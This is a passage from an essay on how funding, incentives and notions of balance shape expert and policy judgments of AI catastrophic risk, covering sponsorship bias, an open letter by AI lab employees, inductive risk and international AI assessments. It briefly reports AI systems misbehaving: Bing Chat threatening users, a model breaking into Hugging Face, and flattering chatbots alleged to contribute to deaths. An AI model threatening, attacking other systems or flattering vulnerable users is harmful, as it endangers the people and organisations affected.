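| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.34 means that if 60 of 100 independent trials favoured a product, about 80 of 100 sponsored trials would. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence for this figure as low quality. The row on harms is the most relevant to AI risk but also the least informative, because the interval is so wide that sponsorship might make reassuring results anywhere from about a third less common to nearly three times as common.

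The sponsored trials did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues conclude that an industry bias exists that the usual checklists can't detect. Companies may also pay mainly for trials of products they have good reason to think will work, which would explain some of the gap without any bias.

The size of the effect probably depends on the field. Five of the 11 earlier studies of surgery counted in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* found a link between sponsorship and positive results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. That comparison includes no independent trials, so it can't show how often such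 products do well without industry money.

### Industry money in AI research

For AI, researchers have mostly measured how common industry ties are. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) classified authors' employers for 58,687 papers on language technology. At least one author was affiliated with a company on 27.65% of the papers overall, and on more than a third in 2024. Only 2.7% of the papers came entirely from company authors, so most of these ties are collaborations with universities. The study counts every such tie as a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone acted on it.

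*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) instead examined the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. This measure gives lower figures partly because many company employees have no grant to acknowledge. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. These citation patterns could help company views spread, but companies also have more computing power and may simply produce more useful papers.

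Neither study compares the papers' conclusions. No study seems to have measured whether funding changes anyone's estimate of AI risk, in either direction. Applying the 1.34 from drug trials to AI risk would be a guess, since an estimate of catastrophe doesn't have a definite result the way a drug trial does. It would be quite feasible to ask several hundred researchers for their estimates every year and see whether those estimates change when the researchers move between universities, AI companies and safety organisations.

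The closest evidence comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.1, when testing whether Facebook improves well-being. In a later collaboration on the 2020 US election, researchers from Meta and universities used a stricter rule that corrects for testing many hypotheses. Leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and an equivalent figure of 0.076 after it, so they reported no significant effect. The result would have been significant under the threshold used for well-being. Both rules are defensible and the studies had different designs, so the difference doesn't prove bias. Bak-Coleman and colleagues were also choosing examples to support a case. But, as with any one-sided scrutiny, the test is whether Meta would have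 chosen the stricter rule if the finding had been welcome.

### The dispute over AI Impacts

People have raised similar suspicions about the funding of work that expresses concern about AI risk. AI Impacts received part of its funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers think these ties influenced the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

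Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, read the questions in the AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior people were less likely to answer.

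Katja Grace replied that she could hardly avoid being called an effective altruist unless she denounced the movement. She said she had written what she considers one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues' beliefs are more varied than people think. That is a decent reply to the suggestion that she can't see the other side, but it doesn't show that the questions were neutral.

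The donors didn't employ the thousands of researchers who answered, so they could have influenced the results only through the wording of the questions or through who took part. AI Impacts' own experiments show that wording can matter a lot. Dietterich's refusal also points to a selection problem, because the median rises if sceptics read the questions and leave. The survey's high completion rate doesn't rule this out, because it excludes anyone who, like Dietterich, never started. These criticisms would be equally strong whoever had funded the survey. The critics have interests too, since Mitchell works for an AI company and specialises in AI ethics, which competes with existential risk for attention.

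### Yoshua Bengio's account

Outsiders can rarely see a scientist's motives, so first-person accounts are useful. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, helped lay the foundations of modern AI and later became one of its most worried critics. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he tries to explain why rational colleagues with similar values disagree so strongly. He says he went on feeling good about his work for years and avoided looking too closely at the danger. He adds that AI seemed so far from human abilities, and his research so academic, that he didn't think about harmful uses. He now calls this "wrong and short-sighted".

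Bengio's account of his earlier view includes both a motive, wanting to feel good about his work, and a prior belief that human-level AI was far away. That belief was not unreasonable when AI systems could do very little. He can't know how much each contributed, and anyone who has changed their mind may be tempted to see their former self as biased.

Evidence alone didn't change his mind either. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shook him, and he told TIME that it was psychologically hard to realise his life's work might be catastrophic. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes the change as more emotional than intellectual, prompted partly by thoughts of his one-year-old grandchild. Love for a grandchild is no better a guide to how AI systems behave than pride in one's research, though it may have made him examine arguments he had been avoiding. He also gave the technical reason that,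 in theory, systems of this kind will almost certainly not behave well.

Bengio then founded LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to build AI that could help keep other systems safe (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 he said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his own research pointed to a technical solution (Fortune, 2026). Self-interest is a weak reason to doubt his views, because it could explain any position he took. A cynic could attribute his early calm to his career, his later alarm to the money it attracted, and his recent optimism to having a solution to fund.

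### Does an incentive discredit a belief?

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Applied to a scientist's view of AI risk, it goes like this:

1. An incentive produced the scientist's belief.
2. Beliefs produced by this incentive don't track the truth, so the scientist would hold this one whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore other people should discount the belief.

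Premise 1 is a claim about causes, and a researcher's salary alone doesn't establish it. A researcher at an AI company who thinks the risk is tiny may have thought so as a student and taken the job for that reason. Her estimates from before she joined would be much better evidence, as would any change after she left. It is also often unclear which view the incentive favors. An AI company gains if customers think its product is safe, but it may also gain from alarm if that leads to strict rules that keep competitors out. If a critic can use the same salary to explain both calm and alarm, it doesn't explain why a researcher holds one view rather than the other.

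In Bayesian terms, premise 2 means that the scientist's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the scientist would be equally likely to make it whether it was true or false. Incentives are rarely that powerful, and some reward accuracy. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, and a company whose model attacks another firm may have to pay for the damage. Even in drug research, sponsored trials don't always favour the sponsor.

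Correcting for a bias requires knowing which cases it affects as well as its average size. Suppose half of all AI models are safe, and independent evaluators declare 60% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones safe. Their verdict of "safe" then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that developers' own evaluators declare models safe 1.34 times as often overall, which is the ratio for conclusions in drug trials. If this raises the rates for safe and dangerous models in the same proportion, they become 80% and 27%. The likelihood ratio is still 3, so a reader shouldn't discount the verdict. But if all the extra "safe" verdicts go to dangerous models, the rates are 60% and 47%, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. A reader who initially gave a model a 50% chance of being safe would end at 75% in the first case and 56% in the second.

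If a speaker would be as likely to make a statement when it is false as when it is true (a likelihood ratio of 1), hearing it shouldn't change the listener's belief. She shouldn't treat a company's reassurance as evidence of danger, or a campaigner's warning as evidence of safety, unless she has some further reason.

An incentive doesn't refute an argument. If a lobbyist points out that eight children can't be split evenly into groups of three, he is right whoever pays him. Motives hardly matter for a proof, a dataset or a computer program that other people can check, but they matter much more for an estimate like "I'd say 10%", which rests mostly on judgment that nobody else can inspect. Incentives can also affect which arguments people look for. A reader with ten sound arguments from people paid to search on one side has a biased sample, much like Kelly's reader who finds real flaws only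 in unwelcome studies. She should accept the arguments and then look for the ones that nobody had a reason to find.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

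People tend to trust statements that go against the speaker's interest, because the speaker has a reason to say the opposite. Employees who warn about their own industry's products seem to be making such statements, since a slowdown could reduce their pay and the value of any shares they own. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes one skeptic, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote, "They could just stop." Other critics suspected the large companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out, a suspicion The Next Web calls "a charge, not a proven motive".

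Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same charge earlier in July, before the letter. He blamed the push for AI controls partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The investor Bill Gurley had applied the idea to AI by 2023, citing the economist George Stigler's view that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, according to Fortune (2023).

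Sinofsky's objection has a good answer. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off if both do so. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome would be for one company.

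| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 4 | 8 |
| Company slows down | 1 | 6 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But both would prefer payoffs of 6 each to 4 each, so both have a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. A company can therefore be sincerely afraid and still refuse to stop alone. The letter is also less impressive as a statement against interest, because companies in this situation want a binding slowdown. The payoff of 6 might come from a safer world or from weaker competition, and we can't tell which from the signatures.

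The details of a proposed rule would be more revealing. A speed limit on developing the most advanced models would do little to protect the leaders' position, because it would let others catch up. An expensive licence would hurt newcomers most. The signatories didn't choose between such rules. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who also signed the letter, had called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and techniques that help China develop powerful models. Those measures could both reduce risk and handicap Anthropic's competitors.

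Other leaders' positions that week also suited their businesses fairly well. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers of all kinds, defended freely available models. But the fit was far from perfect. OpenAI backed both Huang's letter and "Pacing the Frontier", and Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was full of doom.

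In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Anthropic's staff may have signed at a higher rate because they expected their company to gain from the proposal, because they followed their chief executive and colleagues, or because people worried about AI risk were more likely to take a job there. The count can't separate these explanations. People who didn't sign may also have agreed with the letter, or never seen it.

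Signing also carried fairly little risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though nearly a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous and may have feared repercussions. A few comments probably went further than the companies would have liked. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a dangerous race. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed despite firmly opposing regulatory capture. As The Decoder points out, the signatories disagree with one another. One at Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while one at OpenAI feared every path without an early slowdown. Nate Soares, of the safety organisation MIRI, thought the whole letter too soft. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and had allowed the letter to get so many signatures.

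The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of a slowdown, but weak evidence for any particular probability of catastrophe. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative than signatures. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced his company to pause its model training. Even this pause has more than one explanation, because a company whose models have just broken into another firm has both legal and scientific reasons to be careful.

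### What disclosure and recusal can do

Disclosure lets readers see which interests to consider. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a simple statement or checkbox when authors submit a paper. They note that the main association for language-technology research had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement, although journals require one from the same authors. Voluntary disclosure seems patchy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 people on Meta's research blog who had received its funding or fellowships, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company. The gap is only a rough sign of missing disclosures because it compares people with papers. They also found authors who disclosed industry funding but declared no competing interests.

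An honest disclosure doesn't tell readers how far to discount a finding, and it can't reveal a study that a company never published. Openness about methods doesn't always help either. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during a preregistered study of its effects on democracy, and didn't disclose this when the research came out. Disclosure forms also rarely cover peers or selection. People who assess AI risk could add their own estimate and the year they first held it, much as the immigration researchers recorded their politics before they saw any data. Readers could then check whether they held that estimate before they took the job.

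Recusal, in which a person with a stake takes no part in a decision, works well when the decision is narrow and someone else can make it. For example, an engineer with shares in a company shouldn't decide whether its model passes a safety test, and a safety foundation shouldn't be the only judge of an alarming study it funded. Recusal works badly when nearly everyone who understands the question has a stake. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. Outside evaluators may also depend on developers for access to the models.

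A panel on AI catastrophe that excluded everyone with money at stake would lose Bengio, Grace and all the people who signed the letter. The remaining members would still have colleagues to please and opinions they had already defended in public. It would probably be better to let experts with a stake present evidence and answer questions, but leave the final judgment to people who don't gain from either conclusion.

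## What balance between risks and rewards means

Panels, journalists and officials who weigh experts' claims about AI usually promise to be balanced, but the word has at least three meanings, which often conflict. Some people mean equal space, so that the alarmed scientist and the calm one get 500 words each. Others mean confidence in proportion to the evidence, which may give one side almost no weight. Balance can also mean equal standards, under which a welcome claim has to pass the same tests as an unwelcome one, even if all the claims that fail come from one side.

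Two common kinds of statement about AI show why equal standards matter. When a United Nations panel released its first report on AI in July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to the United Nations (2026). In 2024, members of the US Congress argued against a Californian AI bill partly on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Both statements could be true whether the chance of catastrophe is 20% or 0.12%, so neither helps much in choosing between those numbers. Anyone persuaded by one statement but not the other should ask why.

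### When equal space misleads

Climate reporting is the standard example of false balance, presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation alone could explain it. Another 35% covered both views but stressed the human contribution. But when the historian Naomi Oreskes checked 928 abstracts of climate research from 1993 to 2003, she found none that rejected the human contribution. The journalists were mostly following a professional rule about fairness, so even a newspaper with no view on the climate could have misled its readers.

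Giving readers the numbers doesn't fully solve the problem. In a 2016 study, the psychologist Derek Koehler (not the Koehler who studied parapsychologists) told people how many economists took each side on various questions. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at telling near-unanimous questions from divided ones, even though everyone had the same numbers.

Unlike with climate change, experts are split on the risk of AI catastrophe, so giving both sides a hearing isn't false balance. But a producer who wants a lively debate might invite Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it below 1%, and leave out the large group of experts between them. A viewer who splits the difference would end up near 50%, although only 26% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the risk at 25% or more.

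A better panel would reflect the spread of opinion. A producer with room for four guests could use the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament as a guide, and invite one guest near their median estimate of 3%, one from the most worried quarter and one from the least worried. The fourth guest could be someone who thinks nobody can know the probability.

Counting experts is useful only if they know something about the question. Climate scientists can study long records of temperature and carbon dioxide, while AI researchers know how to build AI but have no record of catastrophes to study. Their disagreement is a good reason to hear several views, but it is fairly weak evidence for any particular figure.

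On many narrower questions about AI, the evidence isn't evenly split. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though it adds that nobody has good data on how common it is. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. A programme that invited a guest to deny either finding for the sake of balance would repeat the newspapers' mistake.

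### Liking a technology and judging it

A well-chosen panel can't remove a bias the audience already has. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the reverse. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, because people use one overall feeling (affect) as a shortcut (heuristic) for judging both risks and benefits. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on how favourably people felt about a technology overall.

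Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested the idea with experiments. They told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Many people who were told that the benefits were large then rated the risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Information about risk similarly affected ratings of benefit. The inverse link became stronger when people had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on a feeling.

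There is little evidence for a general rule that useful things are safe. If anything, among the technologies people keep using, the more useful ones should tend to be more dangerous, because people soon abandon anything both dangerous and useless. There are exceptions, such as a medical AI whose many mistakes make it both less useful and more dangerous. But someone who finds that every useful system seems safe, without ever having thought of such a reason, is probably reporting a feeling.

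In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues looked for this pattern in opinions about AI by surveying 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, ranging from "creates many jobs" to "considers humans as a threat". The averages below are on a scale from −100 to +100.

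| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risky | 19 | 35 |
| Useful | 15 | −5 |
| Positive overall | −4 | −20 |

The levels of perceived risk and benefit mean little, since they depend on how many grim scenarios were on the list. The differences between experts and the public are more informative. Experts saw less risk and more benefit in the same scenarios, which fits what Pew found in the United States. They also thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the public did.

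In both groups, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, so one rating explains about 41% of the variation in the other for the public but only 9% for the experts (the squares of the correlations). The experts therefore seem to have judged risk and benefit more independently, though this doesn't mean they judged either correctly. Some of the correlation may come from the random draw of scenarios, because a person who happened to get many grim ones would report high risk and low benefit even without using the affect heuristic.

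Brauner and colleagues also calculated how strongly each rating predicted a person's overall view of AI. Among the public, perceived benefit counted about twice as much as perceived risk, and among experts about three times as much. The ratio for experts is uncertain, because the margin of error on the risk figure alone would allow anything from about two to seven. In addition, 62 of the 119 experts described their own knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert. Still, perceived benefit counted more than perceived risk in both groups, which gives little support to the complaint that the public thinks only about AI's dangers.

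In practice, an assessor should estimate risks and benefits separately. She can write down the benefits, with reasons, before she reads about the risks, or two people can each make one of the estimates. Afterwards she can check whether each fact that changed one estimate should also change the other. If a hospital's AI leaks patient records, she should raise her estimate of its risks, but the leak doesn't change how many tumours it finds. If a model turns out to be better at chemistry than expected, both estimates should probably rise, because the same skill could help design medicines and poisons. If everything she learns makes AI look both safer and more useful, or both more dangerous and less useful, she should suspect that her feelings are influencing her estimates.

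### How much evidence is enough

Even with separate estimates, somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to call a system dangerous or safe. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision always involves values. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to judge whether there is enough to accept it, and how much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we should be much more certain that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

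Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Let p be the probability that an AI model is dangerous, m the harm of wrongly declaring it safe, and f the harm of wrongly declaring it dangerous. Treating the model as dangerous does less expected harm when

p × m > (1 − p) × f, which is the same as p > f / (f + m)

If missing a danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for warning about it is a 10% probability. If missing it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two evaluators who agree on the facts and both put the probability at 5% could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they weigh the two errors differently.

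Several AI companies faced a choice of this kind in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that testing could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies released them with extra safeguards. The companies treated an unproven danger as real because missing it would have been so harmful. Another company with the same test results might have waited for proof before adding safeguards, if it thought unnecessary safeguards were the worse mistake.

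The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that the probability is 5% and let elected officials, who answer to voters, decide what to do about it. This argument is attractive because voters didn't choose the scientists and may not share their values. But Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and has to decide whether the evidence for that is good enough.

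Heather Douglas (2000) gave a more practical reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, which examined studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver at different times counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were hard to classify. A pathologist who calls more of the doubtful slides tumours will cause more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers. Someone has to decide how to classify these slides before anyone can calculate a probability. Ines, the evaluator who had to grade 20 unclear break-ins, faced the same kind of decision.

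Douglas is right that values enter early, but it doesn't follow that scientists should stop reporting probabilities. Ines can report that her count is 37 under a strict rule and 49 under a generous one, and leave the choice of rule to whoever would bear the consequences of a mistake. In a large study, this will work for the few decisions that change the result, but not for the hundreds of small ones.

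Keeping fear of the consequences out of the estimate also prevents officials from unknowingly counting those consequences twice. Suppose a scientist believes the chance of a catastrophe is 2% but reports 10% to be on the safe side. An official who multiplies the 10% by the size of the catastrophe gets an expected harm five times too high, because both of them have allowed for how terrible it would be. A company scientist who lowers the estimate because a delay would be expensive causes the opposite error, since the official will also count the cost of the delay.

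### What a precaution is worth

Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe that would cost L. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the precaution is worth

0.1 × p × L

That is 2% of L for someone who puts the probability at 20%, and 0.012% of L for someone who puts it at 0.12%, so the first person should be willing to pay about 167 times as much as the second. The two probabilities are the median estimates of the concerned and the sceptical participants, respectively, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration.

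That still leaves a lot of room for agreement. If both people value the loss at 1,000 trillion dollars, or somewhat over eight years of the world's economic output, the precaution is worth 20 trillion dollars to the worried person and 120 billion to the sceptic.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth paying if the risk is above | Worried person (20%) | Sceptic (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.05% | Accepts | Accepts |
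| $1 trillion | 1% | Accepts | Rejects |
| $30 trillion | 30% | Rejects | Rejects |

The sceptic and the worried person should both accept cheap measures, but they will disagree about expensive ones. If each measure in a series cost $50 billion and removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the sceptic should stop after nine and the worried person after 57.

Some precautions delay AI progress as well as costing money, and the benefits people lose through the delay should be counted along with the expense. Suppose AI progress would bring benefits worth 6 trillion dollars a year, and a precaution costs no money but postpones them. The worried person should then accept a delay of up to three years and four months, and the sceptic a delay of up to about a week.

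But these two people probably don't expect the same benefits. Someone who thinks AI could end civilisation usually thinks it will be extraordinarily powerful, and may expect benefits of 60 trillion dollars a year. A sceptic who considers AI an ordinary technology might expect 0.6 trillion. The worried person should then accept a delay of four months and the sceptic one of about ten weeks, so they hardly disagree. I invented these figures to show that the risk alone doesn't determine how long to wait. A person who warns of godlike AI when discussing risk, but counts only better chatbots when discussing what we would lose by waiting, is making inconsistent assumptions about how powerful AI will be.

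Liking or disliking AI distorts a scientist's estimates of both its risks and its benefits, and the two errors compound. An enthusiast who estimates half the true risk and twice the true benefits will accept only a quarter of the delay she should.

The calculation also assumes that both people agree on what the precaution does. A sceptic may think it does nothing, and a worried person may fear that it makes things worse by letting less careful developers take the lead. They may also disagree about L. Someone who counts all the people who might live in future centuries could make L a thousand times larger, and the sceptic's 0.12% would then justify spending 120 trillion dollars, about a year of world output, on a single precaution. Most people would take that as a sign that the calculation has gone wrong. Enthusiasts can inflate the benefits in the same way, by imagining a future so wonderful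 that no risk would justify delaying it by a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to these calculations because they consider such probabilities too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection is stronger for the trillion-dollar precaution, where the answer depends entirely on whose guess one uses, than for the 50-billion-dollar one. An official who believes only that the risk is between 0.12% and 20% can approve the smaller precaution without choosing a number. But 0.12% is also a guess, and at 0.001% the precaution would be worth only 1 billion dollars.

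Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the decision, either. A government that accepts the other figures but turns down the trillion-dollar precaution is acting as if the risk were below 1%. It may have good reasons, for instance that it shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a guess. But that argument is about what governments may do to their citizens, and it would be just as good if the guess were right.

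### Waiting for better evidence

If nobody trusts the numbers, it is natural to ask for better evidence before acting. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues took roughly this position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). A passage quoted by Casper and colleagues says that "highly committal" policies should be based on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Bommasani and his colleagues proposed that researchers list the kinds of risk, measure how much AI adds to each compared with existing technology, list the possible policies, and prepare a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

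There is a strong case for requiring a high standard of evidence before acting on AI risk. Laws are hard to repeal, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. A high standard also protects the public from alarm driven more by the current mood than by AI itself.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence isn't neutral, because some risks produce evidence much more readily than others. Companies decide what to disclose, and after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers can easily test whether a model insults people, but measuring its effects on a society is much harder. A harm also leaves no evidence before it first happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986.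 That record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because by the usual statistical standard, nine safe flights rule out only risks above 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They print passages from a 1965 hearing on smoking, a 1990 paper against climate action and the 2024 letter on AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. The exercise is effective but weak evidence, since tobacco and fossil fuels are famous because the danger was real. A fair comparison would include false alarms, such as saccharin, a sweetener that carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 until 2000, after researchers had concluded that the way it causes tumours in rats doesn't apply to people. Those who asked for more evidence about saccharin sounded much the same and were right.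 Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose, which is a reason to read it carefully but doesn't refute it.

Their best argument separates substantive rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on a type of model, from process rules about how they do it, such as requirements to register a model, assess its risks or report accidents. Process rules produce the missing evidence, so a lack of evidence is a reason to introduce reporting sooner, even if it may also be a reason to postpone a ban.

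For example, imagine a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. The trillion-dollar precaution is then worth only half a trillion dollars, so the government should turn it down. Suppose mandatory testing and accident reports have a 10% chance of raising the estimate to 4% and a 90% chance of lowering it to about 0.11%, which average to 0.5%, as Bayes' rule requires. At 4%, the precaution would be worth 4 trillion dollars, 3 trillion more than it costs. A 10% chance of gaining 3 trillion is worth 300 billion, so the government should pay up to that much for the evidence while still refusing the precaution.

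The evidence is worthless if it comes too late to act on or if no possible result would change the decision. It may also be reassuring, as it is nine times out of ten in this example, and people who ask for more reporting should be ready to accept that.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and records of computing power. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while the United Kingdom had adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI risks. The researchers call the downside of registering expensive models "practically negligible" and say that large developers have already promised to do much of the rest. They may be right about registration, but they measured none of the costs, and outside audits could seriously burden a small company. People who want evidence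 of risks before they regulate should also want evidence of costs before they dismiss a rule, and so should their opponents.

The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his colleagues also called for a registry, testing and reports of accidents, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in these measures. In a 2025 article in *Science*, many of the same people argued that policy should help to generate evidence as well as respond to it. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far governments should force companies to provide that evidence, and how long governments should wait before acting on the evidence they have.

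### Two international assessments

Two bodies now try to give governments a shared account of the evidence on AI. Both describe the dilemma that officials who wait for clear evidence may get it too late, and neither recommends policies. They differ considerably in who writes, what they cover and what they do when members disagree.

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair chooses the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on the scope and wording. Governments nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If its members can't agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International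 AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page it last updated in July 2025, also says that objections can be noted this way.

This gives a lot of power to one person with well-known opinions. Bengio has used it to include people who disagree with him. Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition, and its senior advisers included Hinton, as well as Narayanan and Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts, as did dozens of civil society groups. The advisers don't decide what the report says, and a disclaimer states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of them, or even of the chair. Narayanan's name on the list therefore isn't evidence that he accepts the report's account of losing control of AI.

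The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has 28 pages on what general-purpose AI is and can do, 52 on its risks and 50 on managing them. It has no chapter on benefits, though the summary mentions uses in healthcare, science and education. Bengio and colleagues say they focus on risks, and in 2026 they narrowed this to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, dropping topics such as privacy and copyright. A report on risks doesn't have to cover benefits, so this isn't false balance. But an official can't calculate what a precaution is worth from the risks alone. If Finucane's results apply, an official who reads 52 pages about risks may also come to think AI is less useful, without having learned anything about its uses.

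The United Nations panel has a wider task, covering AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military. The United Nations says more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. This process makes it harder for one person to decide the conclusions, but it gives governments a role in choosing the scientists. The United States insisted on a recorded vote, according to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts to Guide Governance & Risks*. The list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* includes China but not the United States.

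The panel's preliminary report defines a balanced analysis as one "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", which is closer to holding risks and benefits to the same standards than to giving them equal space. By that measure the report does fairly well, with some lapses in both directions. Its summary links flattering chatbots to "documented deaths", and a later section also mentions documented cases of death, but that section goes on to describe court cases that only allege chatbots' failures led to deaths. On benefits, the summary says AI agents have made materials discovery more than ten times faster. The laboratory study of this in its reference list, by Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025), found that a new way of running experiments collected at least ten times as much data, which isn't the same as ten times as many discoveries.

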